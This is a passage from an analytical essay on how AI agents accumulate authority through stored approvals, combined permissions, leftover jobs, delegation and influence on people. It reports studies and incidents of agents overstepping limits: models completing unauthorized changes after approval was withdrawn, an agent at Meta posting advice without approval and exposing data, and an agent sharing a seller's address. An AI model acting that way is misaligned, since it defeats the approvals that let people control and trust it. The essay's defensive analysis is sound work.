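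Suppose an agent needs to search a sales folder for prices. ConLeash offers to allow the search in the current file or across the folder, and the user picks the folder. The agent can then search that folder without another prompt. If it later tries to search the user's whole home directory, ConLeash prompts the user again, even though the agent is using the same tool. The user can widen the rule then, so the agent's permissions grow in steps the user can see.

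The researchers replayed 50 real sessions from six developers, with 1,435 tool calls, and marked 291 calls that went beyond what the user had earlier allowed. ConLeash, the researchers' own system, caught 278. Ordinary "always allow" caught none, since it checks only the tool or server. Claude Code's auto mode caught six, but it is meant to judge whether an action is risky in itself, and the researchers do not count its score as a defect. The test favours ConLeash because the researchers decided which calls to mark using the same scheme that ConLeash enforces.

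In the accompanying experiment, the 16 participants chose a lasting approval in 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash and 13.3% with ordinary prompts. Existing rules covered 41.9% of tool calls. Participants chose lasting approvals more often when they could limit them, and each approval allowed less.

ConLeash cannot express a limit such as "allow for today", so even a narrow rule can outlast its task. Permission to search the sales folder, for example, would remain after the sales project ended. ConLeash also relies on a language model to describe each call, which took 4.69 seconds in the tests. The researchers expect that preparing and storing the descriptions in advance would remove most of this delay.

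### When to ask again

Zhang and colleagues raise the objection that task-bound approval, which ends every approval with its task, brings back the prompts that stored approvals are meant to avoid. In their tests, it prevented the abuse of old approvals by blocking all reuse. More prompts may also lead to worse answers, as Anthropic's test with hired testers suggested.

Asking again for approval is most useful when something relevant has changed since the last answer. Zhang and colleagues suggest storing the circumstances that give an approved action its meaning. If those change, the system would show the user the difference and ask again. For `python3 runner.py`, the harness could save a fingerprint of the script and ask only when the script has changed. Zhang and colleagues leave open which circumstances to store, and these are hard to choose. A programmer may edit that script 20 times in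 an afternoon, and a prompt after every edit would soon be as tiresome as the original prompts.

How long an approval lasts should depend on the damage a mistake could do. Permission to run tests in one project can reasonably last for months, because a mistake is usually easy to undo. Permission to change a supplier's bank details should end with the job, even if the agent has to ask the same clerk again next week.

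Users may also consider a request more carefully when it covers a whole task instead of a single call. Claude Code users reject plans far more often than single permission prompts. The comparison is loose, since people also reject plans because they want the work done differently, but it suggests that they read the plans. One approval per task would also mean many fewer interruptions, since 44 of the 100 tasks in the PAuth tests needed at least three tool calls and 26 needed at least five.

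An agent that runs at night needs stored authority, because nobody is there to approve its steps and it would stop at the first one that requires approval. A company could give its payment agent's approval an end date and have the finance manager renew it each month after reviewing the previous month's payments. If the manager forgets, some suppliers will be paid late and their complaints will alert the company, whereas an approval with no end date could stay in place without anyone complaining.

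## Permitted operations that combine into something nobody approved

An agent that keeps old permissions as it receives new ones may be able to combine them. Composition means combining separately permitted operations to produce a result that none of them produces alone. The accounts-payable agent could schedule payments from its first day, and an administrator later let it edit supplier records. Each permission was granted for a good reason, but together they may let the agent change a supplier's bank details and then pay money into the new account, although nobody at the company decided that it should pay accounts no person had checked.

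The operations can be much more ordinary than payments. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) describes an agent that reads a file, processes its content and writes the output. No step is unsafe on its own, but an attacker who controls the input file may be able to choose other files for the agent to write to.

### Separation of duties

Businesses guarded against dangerous combinations long before they had computers. Under separation of duties, a company divides a sensitive process between people so that nobody can complete it alone. One clerk sets up suppliers and another pays them, so a dishonest clerk who invents a supplier still needs a colleague's help to get the money.

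Designers of access control systems adopted the idea. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) recounts how role-based access control came to support such constraints. Kuhn analysed mutually exclusive roles, where a person who has one cannot receive the other. Bertino, Ferrari and Atluri formalised rules that can restrict who performs each task in a workflow and in what order. With such rules, a company could let one clerk hold both roles but stop that clerk from paying any supplier whose record they had changed.

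Security teams call permissions that are reasonable separately but dangerous together a "toxic combination". Campbell (2026), in *Agentic Shadow Infrastructure*, notes that specialists have long known about such pairs and that software can search an account's permissions for them. The software compares the permissions with a catalogue of known patterns. It would probably flag the payment agent if someone ran it on agents' accounts as well as employees', because being able to both edit supplier records and pay suppliers is a textbook conflict in finance.

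A catalogue helps less with combinations that nobody has seen before. An agent with 40 tools has 780 possible pairs of tools and 9,880 groups of three. Most are harmless, but no auditor will check them all. Auditors can learn which human job roles conflict because those roles change slowly, but a team can connect an agent to a new tool in an afternoon.

### Chains of access

In some combinations, each step makes the next one possible. Suppose a help-desk account can reset a server administrator's password, and the administrator's account can open a backup that contains the payroll. No single permission lets the help-desk account read the payroll, but anyone who controls that account can read it in two steps.

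Security analysts find such chains with attack graphs, which map the steps an intruder could take through a network. BloodHound, a widely used tool of this kind, draws identities, permissions and resources as points with arrows between them, then follows the arrows to find what each identity can reach. Long before such tools existed, Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman asked whether a user could ever acquire a given right through a series of permitted changes, and found that in general this is very hard to decide.

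The payment agent needs permission to edit records and permission to make payments, both at once, to pay an unchecked account. Neither permission gives it the other. A graph in which every arrow leads from one permission to one consequence cannot show this combination directly. Some attack graphs can because, as Parisel explains, their steps have explicit preconditions, and a step may have more than one.

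### Secrets worked out from harmless data

Permitted reads can also combine to reveal information that a program is designed to withhold. The reporting program described earlier does not show individual salaries, but it returns the company-wide total. An agent requests the total in March and again in April, and gets $412,000 and then $418,500. The staff directory shows that one person joined in between and nobody left. If nobody else's pay changed, the new employee earns $6,500 a month. The agent had permission to run both queries and read the directory, and it never opened the payroll file.

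Security researchers call this inference, or aggregation when the sensitivity comes from collecting many harmless items in one place. Confidentiality labels offer limited protection. Denning's work on information flow, which Parisel also builds on, arranges labels in an order and gives combined data a label at least as strict as each of its sources. But combining two reports marked "internal" produces another "internal" document, even if a reader can work out a secret from the pair. To prevent this, someone has to know in advance that the reports are more sensitive together and add a rule for them.

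Agents make inference easier because collecting facts from several systems is a normal part of their work. An agent that prepares a staffing summary might include the new employee's salary because it was easy to calculate. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews 89 sources and names limits on aggregation as one of the main unresolved gaps. It also separates the record of who gave authority to whom from the record of where information came from and where it may go. In the salary example, nobody gave the agent new access, so the record of authority would show nothing unusual, and the company would have to track the information to notice what happened.

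### The closure of a set of capabilities

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, mathematically models operations that work only in combination. Spera calls anything a system can do a "capability", which is broader than Hardy's references to particular files. A system has a finite set V of capabilities and a list of rules. Each rule has the form (S, T), where S and T are sets of capabilities, and means that anyone who has everything in S can obtain everything in T. If any member of S is missing, the rule has no effect.

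Mathematicians call this structure a directed hypergraph. In an ordinary directed graph, an arrow connects one point to another. In a hypergraph, a single arrow can start from several points together, so it can represent a requirement for both permissions.

The closure of a starting set A, written cl(A), is everything reachable from A by applying the rules until nothing new appears:

1. Start with C₀ = A.
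2. Find every rule (S, T) whose whole input S is already in the current set, and add its results T. This gives C₁, then C₂, and so on.
3. Stop when a round adds nothing. The final set is cl(A).

Spera illustrates this with an AI travel agent that starts with two capabilities, reading a customer's request and looking up the customer's profile. The request lets the agent search for flights, hotels and visa rules. It can then use the searches and the profile to compare prices. Once it has prices and visa clearance, it can book a flight, and once it has booked both the flight and a hotel, it can create an itinerary. After five rounds, the agent has twelve capabilities.

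To study safety, Spera adds a set F of forbidden capabilities. A starting set is safe if its closure contains nothing from F.

### The payment agent's two permissions

For the accounts-payable agent, let v be the ability to edit supplier records, p the ability to schedule payments, and f the ability to pay a party that no person has vetted. The company forbids f, so F = {f}. There is one rule, ({v, p}, {f}). The three closures are:

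- cl({v}) = {v}. The rule also needs p, so it adds nothing.
- cl({p}) = {p}. The rule also needs v, so it adds nothing.
- cl({v, p}) = {v, p, f}. Both inputs are present, so the first round adds f and the second adds nothing.

The sets {v} and {p} are each safe, but their union is not. Spera's central theorem is that two safe sets of capabilities can be unsafe when combined, and the proof is the example above with different letters. A reviewer who checked and approved v and p separately would have made no mistake in either check, but would still have approved an agent that can do f.

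The rule depends on how the payment system works. An update added it by making the system take bank details from supplier records. Before that, the list of rules was empty, and cl({v, p}) was just {v, p}. In Spera's terms, growth in grants adds a member to the starting set, and growth in reach adds a rule. The administrator who granted v and the engineer who installed the update each supplied part of what the agent needed for f, and neither would have found f in their own change.

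The closure also depends on whose capabilities go into the starting set. The calculation for {v} is valid only if no one but the agent pays suppliers. If a finance clerk also makes payments from the same records, an agent with v alone can change the account number and wait for the clerk to send the money. The reviewer would then have to include the clerk's ability to pay in the starting set, and v alone would no longer look safe.

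This calculation does not track growth in total effect. An agent that can schedule payments has p whether it makes one payment or eleven, and a set of capabilities does not record the amount paid so far. *Capability Safety as Datalog* (Spera, 2026), a follow-up that translates the framework into a standard logic language for databases, confirms that the framework cannot do arithmetic and does not directly cover capabilities that are later withdrawn. Closure can therefore detect the combination of editing and paying, but not the month when payments to a new supplier pass $50,000.

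### From closures to a list of conflicts

Spera calls the set {v, p} a minimal unsafe set because taking away either member makes it safe. A company with a list of all its minimal unsafe sets could check whether an agent's permissions contain any of them. The list would be a separation-of-duties catalogue that software works out from the rules, instead of one that auditors write from experience. It could include groups of three or four permissions that no auditor had thought of, although compiling a complete list can take too long for a large system.

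The calculation cannot find a rule that nobody has written down. Someone first has to know that the payment system takes bank details from supplier records, and at many companies only the engineers who maintain the system know this. Once the rule is on the list, finding f is easy. *ToolGuardian* (2026), which applies written rules to agents' tool calls, similarly reports that the logic software took negligible time and that most of the effort went into designing the rules, defining exceptions and checking the results.

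With the rule written down, the company can choose which part to change. It could take away v, which would return the copying to a clerk, or p, which would defeat the purpose of the agent. It could also make the payment system hold any payment to a changed account until a person confirms the new details. The agent would keep both permissions but could no longer pay an account that nobody had checked.

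### How often capabilities depend on each other

Spera tested whether joint requirements are common in agents' work by examining 900 trajectories (recorded sequences of tool calls) from two public benchmarks whose tasks need several tools. In 42.6% of the trajectories (95% confidence interval 39.4% to 45.8%), at least one step needed two or more other capabilities together. The share was 47.4% in ToolBench G3 and 36.5% in TaskBench DAG.

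A joint dependency can be harmless. The travel agent needs both a flight and a hotel booking to produce an itinerary, which is what the customer wants. The benchmarks did not list forbidden results, so we cannot tell from the data how many of the joint dependencies would have been harmful. The share could be close to zero. Spera accepts that the figures show only that joint dependencies are common in these tasks, not that any real safety incident happened.

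Spera also reports that a planner following a simple workflow committed "AND-violations" in 38.2% of the joint cases, meaning that it started a step before all the required inputs were ready. These are scheduling errors, not breaches of anyone's access rules. Spera's own planner is designed to wait for every input, so it could not commit any.

The 42.6% figure is also uncertain. An automated rule identified the dependencies in ToolBench. Two people labelled a tenth of the trajectories by hand and agreed well with each other (a kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce), but Spera concedes that the rule might still count too many dependencies or too few. One team processed both benchmarks, and the paper lists results for two more, AgentBench and Gorilla, as pending. The follow-up paper gives the same percentage and interval for sessions in a telecoms deployment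 with 12 capabilities, which does not match the description in the first paper. Until someone else repeats the count, it is safer to say "roughly four in ten".

If roughly 40% of multi-tool tasks involve a joint dependency, a monitor that flagged every new combination would interrupt a lot of ordinary work, so a company has to specify which combined results it forbids.

### How new the theorem is

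The abstract of *Safety is Non-Compositional* presents the theorem as, to Spera's knowledge, the first formal proof of its kind. In the body of the paper, however, Spera writes that the underlying observation is not new in mathematics. Logicians, he notes, have long known it from rules of the form "if a and b, then c", and security researchers have studied escalation through combined privileges for decades. The follow-up goes further and states that any system with such "if a and b, then c" rules will behave this way.

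This more modest account is right. Separation of duties already assumes that two harmless roles can be harmful together, and anyone who accepts that already accepts the theorem. Spera also argues that ordinary graphs cannot represent the problem, but concedes that they can if the analyst adds an artificial point meaning "has both v and p". The framework contributes a clear way to state the problem for agents, and methods for finding unsafe sets and showing which capabilities led to them.

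One of the paper's other theorems is wrong as stated. Spera claims that adding capabilities has diminishing returns, meaning that a new capability never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller one. The payment example contradicts this. Adding p to an empty set yields one new capability, p itself, but adding p to {v} yields two, p and f. The error undermines a guarantee about choosing which capabilities to acquire next, but it does not affect the theorem about unsafe unions, which the same example proves.

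Spera also has a commercial interest in the work. He lists an affiliation with Minerva CQ, a company in California, on both papers, and in the first he discloses a provisional patent on its methods. A reader can check the three-capability proof in a minute, so the patent is no reason to doubt it. The commercial interest matters more for the claims of novelty and the benchmark results, which outsiders have not yet reproduced.

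### From a possible combination to an actual one

Closure shows what an agent could do with its capabilities, but not how likely the agent is to do it. *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (2026) describes how one agent skill, a packaged ability that users add to an agent, can lead to the harmful use of another.

One skill can supply information that another is missing. For instance, a skill that searches for servers may return the address that a second skill needs before it can delete anything. A skill can also make a later action seem more credible. If an audit skill reports that a supplier looks trustworthy, the agent may examine that supplier's next request less closely.

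The agent may mistake a finding for permission. Suppose the payment agent uses a skill that compares requests with the company's files, and the skill returns "this request appears documented". That describes only the paperwork, but the agent could treat it as approval to change the bank details. This can happen even if nobody has hidden an instruction in the text. Anthropic's classifier made a similar error when it treated earlier remarks as consent for actions they did not cover.

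Adding the search skill enlarges the closure because it gives the agent the address it needs to delete anything. Misplaced trust and mistaken approval don't change the closure, but they make a harmful combination more likely. For example, the payment agent could do f both before and after it installed the skill that compares requests with the company's files. A company can ignore misplaced trust and mistaken approval if it only wants to know what is possible, but not if it has to decide which of fifty possible combinations to fix first.

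### Dividing the work between two agents

The obvious way to restore separation of duties is to give v to a records agent and p to a payments agent, so that neither has both permissions. Formally, this is the same arrangement as having two clerks.

Under Spera's criterion, a group of agents is unsafe if their pooled capabilities contain a minimal unsafe set. The pool here is still {v, p}, so dividing the capabilities between agents makes no difference. This may seem too strict, since two agents that have no influence on each other cannot combine their capabilities. Parisel therefore counts a possible influence only where two agents "meet", which they do if one can write to something the other reads or if they can exchange messages.

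The records agent and the payments agent are connected through the supplier record, which one edits and the other reads. If the records agent changes an account number because of a fraudulent email, the payments agent will pay the supplier's next genuine invoice into the new account. This can happen without the agents communicating or sharing a goal, and each does only what its role allows.

Two clerks are safer than two agents in this position because the second clerk might notice something odd, call the supplier, or refuse to go along with a fraud for fear of losing their job. A payments agent that only checks the invoice against the record does none of these things. If both agents run on the same model, the second may also accept the false email that misled the first. Dividing the permissions helps only if the second agent, or a person, checks the change against a source that the first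 agent cannot alter.

Parisel's method has to leave out some meetings, since a large company's agents would otherwise all appear to influence one another. It keeps a meeting only if the resources the two agents can use are far enough apart in the company's structure. The distance between two resources is:

distance = F × 2^−(2D + 1)

D is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both resources, with the whole company at depth 0, and F is a sensitivity factor between 1 and 2. A finance resource and an engineering resource share only the company, so D = 0 and the distance is at least 0.5. Two resources inside finance have D = 1, so the distance is at most 2 × 0.125 = 0.25.

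Parisel suggests that a company might set its threshold at the smallest distance that crosses between departments, which here would be at least 0.5. If everything the records agent and the payments agent use belongs to finance, their meeting would fall below that threshold and the analysis would exclude it. Parisel intends the method for risks that cross organisational boundaries and expects local controls to handle the rest, so the company would still need its old separation-of-duties checks to catch its most obvious problem.

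### Approved changes that drift into trouble

Spera's theorem compares sets of capabilities at one moment, but a company usually assembles its agent's permissions over months. In a preprint about that process, Campbell uses the term "composition drift" for the departure of an agent's tools, data sources, permissions and helpers from what the company originally approved. The preprint has not been peer reviewed and contains no experiment. Campbell is professionally affiliated with IBM but wrote it independently.

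In the preprint's introduction and conclusion, trouble starts when the closure of everything approved so far first exceeds the union of what each change authorised. If the approvals authorised g₁, g₂ and so on up to gₙ, and B is the set of components the agent now has, the condition is:

cl(B) ⊄ g₁ ∪ g₂ ∪ … ∪ gₙ

The symbol ⊄ means "is not contained in". Some result is now possible that no approval covered.

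Campbell demonstrates this with an invented agent that analyses one dataset and writes summaries. The company approves three changes in turn:

| Approved change | Terms of the approval | Part in the combined result |
|---|---|---|
| The agent may create temporary stores | Internal only, for the first dataset, with a time limit | A place to keep a copy |
| The agent may read a second, sensitive dataset | To improve the summaries | Something sensitive to copy |
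| The agent may use a child worker, a second agent that inherits its access | To process large inputs faster | Another agent that can reach the copy |

To do its job more efficiently, the agent then copies the second dataset into a store meant for the first, keeps the store past its time limit as a searchable index, and gives the child worker a lasting credential to query it. The company now has a permanent copy of sensitive data that isn't listed in any inventory, even though nobody attacked the agent.

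A second sequence shows that adding components is not a problem in itself. The company gives the same agent another summarising tool, a higher limit on how often it may send reports, and a tool for formatting them. The agent again gains three components, but they only let it write more summaries in more styles.

### Two tests for the same problem

Campbell's formal definition differs from the one in the introduction. It requires each change to fit the company's policy when someone approves it. Drift becomes a failure when the agent's combined reach goes outside that policy, rather than when it exceeds the sum of the approvals.

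The two tests give different results for combinations that are new but harmless. An agent with one approval to book flights and another to book hotels can also produce an itinerary, which neither approval covers. Only the first test would flag the itinerary. Since joint dependencies seem to be common, the policy test is much more practical. It also takes more work, because someone has to write the policy. The payment company would need a rule that the agent may never pay a party no person has vetted. Campbell acknowledges that an incomplete policy is a serious risk.

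The scenario is less clear-cut than Campbell suggests. The first approval covered stores for the first dataset only, and only for a limited time. If the storage system enforced those terms, the agent could not put the second dataset there or keep it past the limit. The scenario works only if the terms are in the approval ticket but the software enforces just "may create stores". That is realistic, given how little of an approval coding agents keep when they turn it into a rule. But part of the harm then comes from unenforced limits, not from combining permitted operations. Campbell's model allows for this because it counts a failure as realised only if the combined ability survives the controls actually in place.

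Campbell also places the crossing at the third change, when the agent gains its child worker. But the agent needs only the first two changes to copy the sensitive dataset into a store, so a stricter analyst would place the crossing one approval earlier. The preprint doesn't specify how to calculate what a set of components can reach, so where the crossing falls depends on which consequences the analyst thinks to include.

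Campbell argues that toxic-combination software examines permissions at a single moment, while drift concerns how they built up. But the policy test uses only the components and the policy in force at the time, so a company that ran an ordinary combination check after every approval, with the same rules, would find the same crossing at the same step. The history is still useful because it records who approved each contributing change and on what terms, so the company knows whom to ask and which permission it can most easily withdraw. Campbell proposes an experiment to compare the two approaches but has not run it.

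Testing at each approval would still be better than waiting for the result to appear. When the agent gains its child worker, everything it runs has been approved, so comparing the approved components with the actual ones shows no difference. The comparison reveals the unlisted copy only after the agent has made it.

For the payment agent, the company would run the test when the administrator adds v to a role that already contains p. It would also need to run the test when engineers update the payment system, which is easier to forget because the agent itself has not changed.

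## Lasting changes, delegation and influence on people

An update to the payment system extended the accounts-payable agent's reach without changing its role. An agent's reach can also depend on things it made earlier, other agents that follow its instructions, and employees who act on what it writes. An administrator who reads the agent's role won't see any of these.

### What stays behind when a permission goes

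Suppose the company lets the payment agent create scheduled jobs for one week, and the agent sets up a nightly export of supplier balances to a shared folder. When the week ends, the administrator removes the permission, but the export continues because the scheduler runs it under a separate account. If the agent can still edit the job's settings file, it can still choose which records the job exports.

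Creating the job didn't add to the agent's authority at the time, because the agent was already permitted to make that call. But if an administrator later removes the permission, the job leaves the agent with more authority than the administrator thinks.

If the agent could not edit the settings, the export would be a lasting result of authority the agent once had, rather than authority it still has. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) similarly distinguishes lasting changes in the world from an agent's continuing permission to act.

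 Deleting the agent's account would end its control over the export, but the export itself would go on.

Stopping the agent may not be enough either. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) lists things that can keep a task's authority in effect after the task ends, including queued messages, timers, reservations and credentials derived from the original one. In the paper's example, a controller receives accurate confirmation that a task has stopped, revokes its token and sees its process exit. But a queue has already accepted a message from the task, so a remote worker can still complete a reservation.

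Zhu and Wang tested this in scripted runs without outside providers. Cancelling the task did not stop an effect that was already scheduled, and neither did blocking new grants. The effect stopped only when the receiving service also rejected work from the ended task.

Code that an agent leaves behind can also run outside the harness's rules. Course slides from UT Austin give the example of a grading program that calls a university's course site. The harness's permission rules do not apply to that call because it is not a tool call, and the operating system cannot check whether a grade is correct.

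Stored text can steer later work too. Many coding agents load instruction files when they start, and *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) warns that an agent cannot tell whether the user or an added skill wrote an entry in them. The entry usually remains after the skill is removed. Ordinary working files can have the same influence, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Cross-Session Attacks via Persistent Artifacts in Agent Skill Composition* (2026), because a later session reads them without the conversation that produced them.

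In May 2026, malicious code in about 323 packages on npm, a public library of JavaScript software, changed the start-up settings of coding agents and editors so that the code ran again whenever they opened. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) concludes that clearing the conversation or replacing the model would not have removed that code.

Scheduled tasks can also outlast an agent's approval settings. In tests of command-line agents, *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) found that scheduled tasks persisted, but a resumed session did not inherit its earlier permission mode. However, one of those tasks did not run when the agent was used without an interactive screen. Researchers have paid little attention to permissions in agent memory. Of the 435 works surveyed in *Always-On Agents* (2026), only 72 dealt with authority at all.

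### Permanent changes under a lapsed approval

Shajari's trading system rechecked an order's authority just before sending it. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, studies what happens when a service skips this check. Suppose a clerk approves new bank details for a supplier, then learns that the supplier's email was fake and withdraws the approval. The agent still submits the change it had prepared, and the records system accepts it.

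Santos-Grueiro proposes that the service require one complete, current justification for the exact change. The approval must still be in force and cover that change, the facts it relied on must still hold, any earlier steps it required must be finished, and the route the agent took to the change must still be allowed. A program called CommitGate selects a justification, and the service checks it again in the same indivisible step as the write. Neither CommitGate nor the service may assemble a justification from parts of several approvals.

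The main experiment gave five models 18 tasks on local services. The models' instructions allowed a change only while the approval and its conditions held. After the agent's first preparation step or write, the owner withdrew the approval or changed one of the conditions. Some agents received no signal of this, some received a notice, and some had a tool for checking the current status. For services that did not check whether the approval still held, the table gives the share of runs in which the agent finished the task through an unauthorized change.

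| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

Fable's totals are smaller because its provider refused some of the requests.

In 22 of the 36 cases, no tool available to the agent could have revealed the change, so the first column does not show that the models ignored their instructions. In the other 14, a fresh read would have revealed it, but GPT still completed eight without authority and Sonnet completed nine. The status tool helped mainly when a model used it. GPT checked after the change in 34 runs and Sonnet in 12. Notices worked better, but they can arrive too late. Qwen made 12 of its 15 unauthorized changes by sending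 the write together with the preparation.

An agent's own change can also make its next approval out of date. In another test, each of the five models requested two changes to the same support ticket, and an approver accepted both based on version 7. The first change created a new version, so the second approval no longer matched the ticket. LangChain, a framework for building agents, applied the second change anyway in all five cases.

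Services that checked approval at the moment a change was written refused every unauthorized change in the main experiment, but this was guaranteed because the experiment judged the changes by the same rule. The agents' behaviour after a refusal is more informative. In a set of coding tasks, the owner silently withdrew approval to publish to a live site. GPT, Fable and Sonnet still published there in all 12 runs when the service did not check approval. When it did, they published to a separately approved test site in 11 runs and stopped in one. So the refusals did not prevent useful work when the agent had another permitted option.

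Task scores can hide the problem. On three customer-service tasks from a public benchmark, every model except Qwen made the unauthorized change in all three runs after a late withdrawal of permission. The benchmark gave full credit because it checks only the final database.

Santos-Grueiro also collected 17 security advisories about fixed flaws in Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In 12, the product did something the approval had never covered. In five, the approval remained in force after a relevant change, such as a rewritten script. Thirteen of the advisories concern OpenClaw, and Santos-Grueiro does not use them to estimate how often such failures happen.

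The study does not test leftover accounts or jobs. The nightly export would have passed the proposed check when the agent created it, because the permission was in force at the time. To stop the export later, the company would need to check each night's run against an approval that could expire.

### What a second agent receives

An agent can hand part of its work to another agent, called a sub-agent. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) treats delegation as a transfer of authority and responsibility as well as a division of work. What a sub-agent can do depends on whether it inherits the first agent's credentials, as Campbell's child worker did, receives a narrower credential for the subtask, or uses its own account.

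*Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*, a draft by Bucci, Caballero and Karp for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, sets out how authority should narrow when agents delegate it. An agent may pass on all the authority it holds but no more, and software must enforce the limits at every hand-off because they do not carry over automatically. The payment agent, with its $5,000 limit, could allow a sub-agent to pay one supplier up to $3,000. That sub-agent could then delegate authority to pay only the same supplier, up to $3,000 at most.

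Banning further delegation would not solve the problem. Bucci and colleagues expect a ban to lead agents to share credentials, since an agent that cannot pass on a limited permission can still pass on its password. The sub-agent would then have all of the first agent's access.

Even perfect narrowing does not limit what the first agent can bring about. Let A be the payment agent, with permissions P(A), and B a reporting agent, with permissions P(B). A passes B a set of permissions D. Narrowing requires

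D ⊆ P(A)

but B can act with

D ∪ P(B)

because it still has its own permissions. If B does what A asks, A can have effects that depend on P(B). Suppose B's owner later gives it access to the payroll. A's reach may then grow, although P(A) and D are unchanged. Bucci and colleagues accept that a delegate may combine permissions in this way, and they want a check on the combined authority when the delegate acts.

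The first agent often passes on only a text prompt, so D is empty and B works entirely with its own permissions. A finance manager might write, "Pay Hartley's June invoices, but hold any with new bank details." The payment agent might shorten this to "Pay Hartley's June invoices" when it instructs a sub-agent, which removes the condition. The payment system would not have enforced the condition anyway, because it checks only that each payment is under $5,000.

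This is another case of the confused deputy, with one agent in the role of Hardy's user and another in the role of the compiler. In an example from the UT Austin slides, an agent receives the goal "fix grades and notify everyone" and credentials for the live system. The goal doesn't specify which grades to fix or what message to send, so the only firm limits on the agent are those of its credentials.

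Tomašev and colleagues explain why a mistake of this kind can spread between agents. They borrow the term "zone of indifference" from the study of organisations, where it means the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without much thought. Current models generally comply with a request unless it conflicts with their safety training or system instructions, so a small misunderstanding can pass through several agents without any of them questioning it.

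Tomašev and colleagues propose that agents challenge requests that are permitted but ambiguous in context. That would help with a vague prompt, but "Pay Hartley's June invoices" isn't vague, and the sub-agent has no sign that a condition is missing. It would need the manager's original wording, or a credential that excludes payments to changed accounts. In *Position*, South, Marro and colleagues argue for extending existing web protocols to make delegation to agents authenticated and auditable, which would at least let the sub-agent verify who had delegated the task.

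The original wording can also go out of date. If the manager cancels the payment run after the hand-off, the sub-agent may carry on with a token that is still valid. Bucci and colleagues call this "ghost execution".

Shutting down the sub-agent can go too far if it also works for someone else. Zhu and Wang consider a worker that two independent parties have authorized. Deleting it when one withdraws would stop the other's legitimate work, but leaving it alone might let the withdrawn task continue. Their method keeps the worker running, but only under the remaining party's authority. If a service cannot show that it has blocked the old work, the method reports the result as indeterminate instead of assuming success.

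### The incident at Meta

An agent can also cause something to happen through a person. In March 2026, Meta employees gained access to sensitive data after a colleague followed an agent's advice. The Information broke the story, using internal communications and an incident report. Together with later accounts, its reporting gives this sequence:

1. An employee posted a technical question on an internal forum.
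2. An engineer used an in-house agent to analyse the question.
3. The agent posted an answer on the forum without the engineer's approval.
4. The employee who had asked the question followed the advice, according to Engadget's *A Meta agentic AI sparked a security incident by acting without permission*.
5. For about two hours, company and user data were open to employees who were not authorized to see them.

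Meta rated the incident Sev 1, its second-highest severity level. The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* reports that the company found no evidence that anyone had exploited the access.

Accounts differ on whether the agent exposed the data itself. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident* (2026) attributes the exposure to inaccurate advice and an agent acting without approval, but does not make clear who changed the access. According to news reports, the agent posted to the forum without approval, and a person then took the step that exposed the data. The agent must therefore have had working access to the forum.

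Meta's spokesperson said the agent "took no action aside from providing a response to a question", according to NDTV's *Rogue AI Agent At Meta Exposes Sensitive Data*. Meta may have had an interest in blaming an employee rather than its agent, but the sequence of events that Engadget and The Decoder report, citing The Information, supports the company on this point. The agent probably used valid access to post and only gave advice about the change that did the damage. NDTV does not report which setting the employee changed, or why the agent could post without approval.

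What an agent can affect by posting on a forum depends on who reads its posts. If someone who controls access to a database joins the forum, the agent's posts can lead to changes in that database, even though the agent's account and the forum software haven't changed.

*An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* (Sataua, 2026) reports a later case in which Meta's Muse agent shared a seller's home address with a buyer on Facebook Marketplace and arranged a pickup without the seller's knowledge. The agent relied on the buyer to make a visit it could not make itself.

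### Whether a person's decision counts

An agent's authority should arguably include what people decide to do on its advice, partly because the effect is often foreseeable. Engineers post questions on a technical forum because they intend to use the answers, so a wrong answer about access settings will probably lead to wrong settings eventually.

The effect may also be repeatable. The careless approvals in Anthropic's test with hired testers suggest that some people approve an agent's requests almost as reliably as a program would. Tomašev and colleagues describe ride-hailing systems in which software assigns work to drivers and sets their targets. The drivers' journeys are a large part of what such software can bring about.

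After the Meta incident, Nik Kairinos, whose company RAIDS AI sells AI safety tools, told ITPro that the agent needed no privileged access. "It just needed a human to trust its output," he said in *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*. A company that restricts only the agent's credentials would not guard against this.

The counterargument is that a responsible person made the decision. Meta's spokesperson pointed out that the employee knew the answer came from a bot and could have made other checks. The company also said that a human could have given the same bad advice, according to 24 Chasa's *Голям теч на данни в Meta заради препоръки на AI агент*, a Bulgarian account of the Guardian's reporting. We would not normally say that a colleague who gives bad advice about a database has authority over it.

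Counting every possible influence as authority would also make the idea useless, because the company could no longer use it to distinguish a dangerous agent from a harmless one. An agent that can email the chief executive would have the chief executive's authority, and a chatbot with no tools would have authority over anything its users control.

Meta can rightly hold the employee responsible for the change and still recognise that its agent's posts can lead to exposed data.

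The objection about counting too much is stronger, but looking at how the person decides can answer it. As with two agents, a second check helps only if it uses a source that the first agent cannot alter. An estimate of the agent's authority should include a clerk's approvals of new bank details if the clerk relies on the agent's own summary, but generally not if the clerk calls the supplier first.

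By this test, the Meta incident is a possible but unproven case. The effect was foreseeable, but one incident cannot show whether engineers at Meta usually follow the agent without checking. Meta's comparison with a human adviser is only partly reassuring. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist quoted in 24 Chasa, notes that an engineer with two years' experience has learned what might break, while an agent doesn't know this unless someone tells it.

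The payment company could test its clerks by planting a few false recommendations, with the payments blocked, and counting how many the clerks approve. It would have to repeat the test because the clerks' behaviour can change. A clerk who called every supplier in January may stop after several hundred correct recommendations, and the agent could then redirect a payment that it could not have redirected before.

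## Why organisations do not see the accumulated authority

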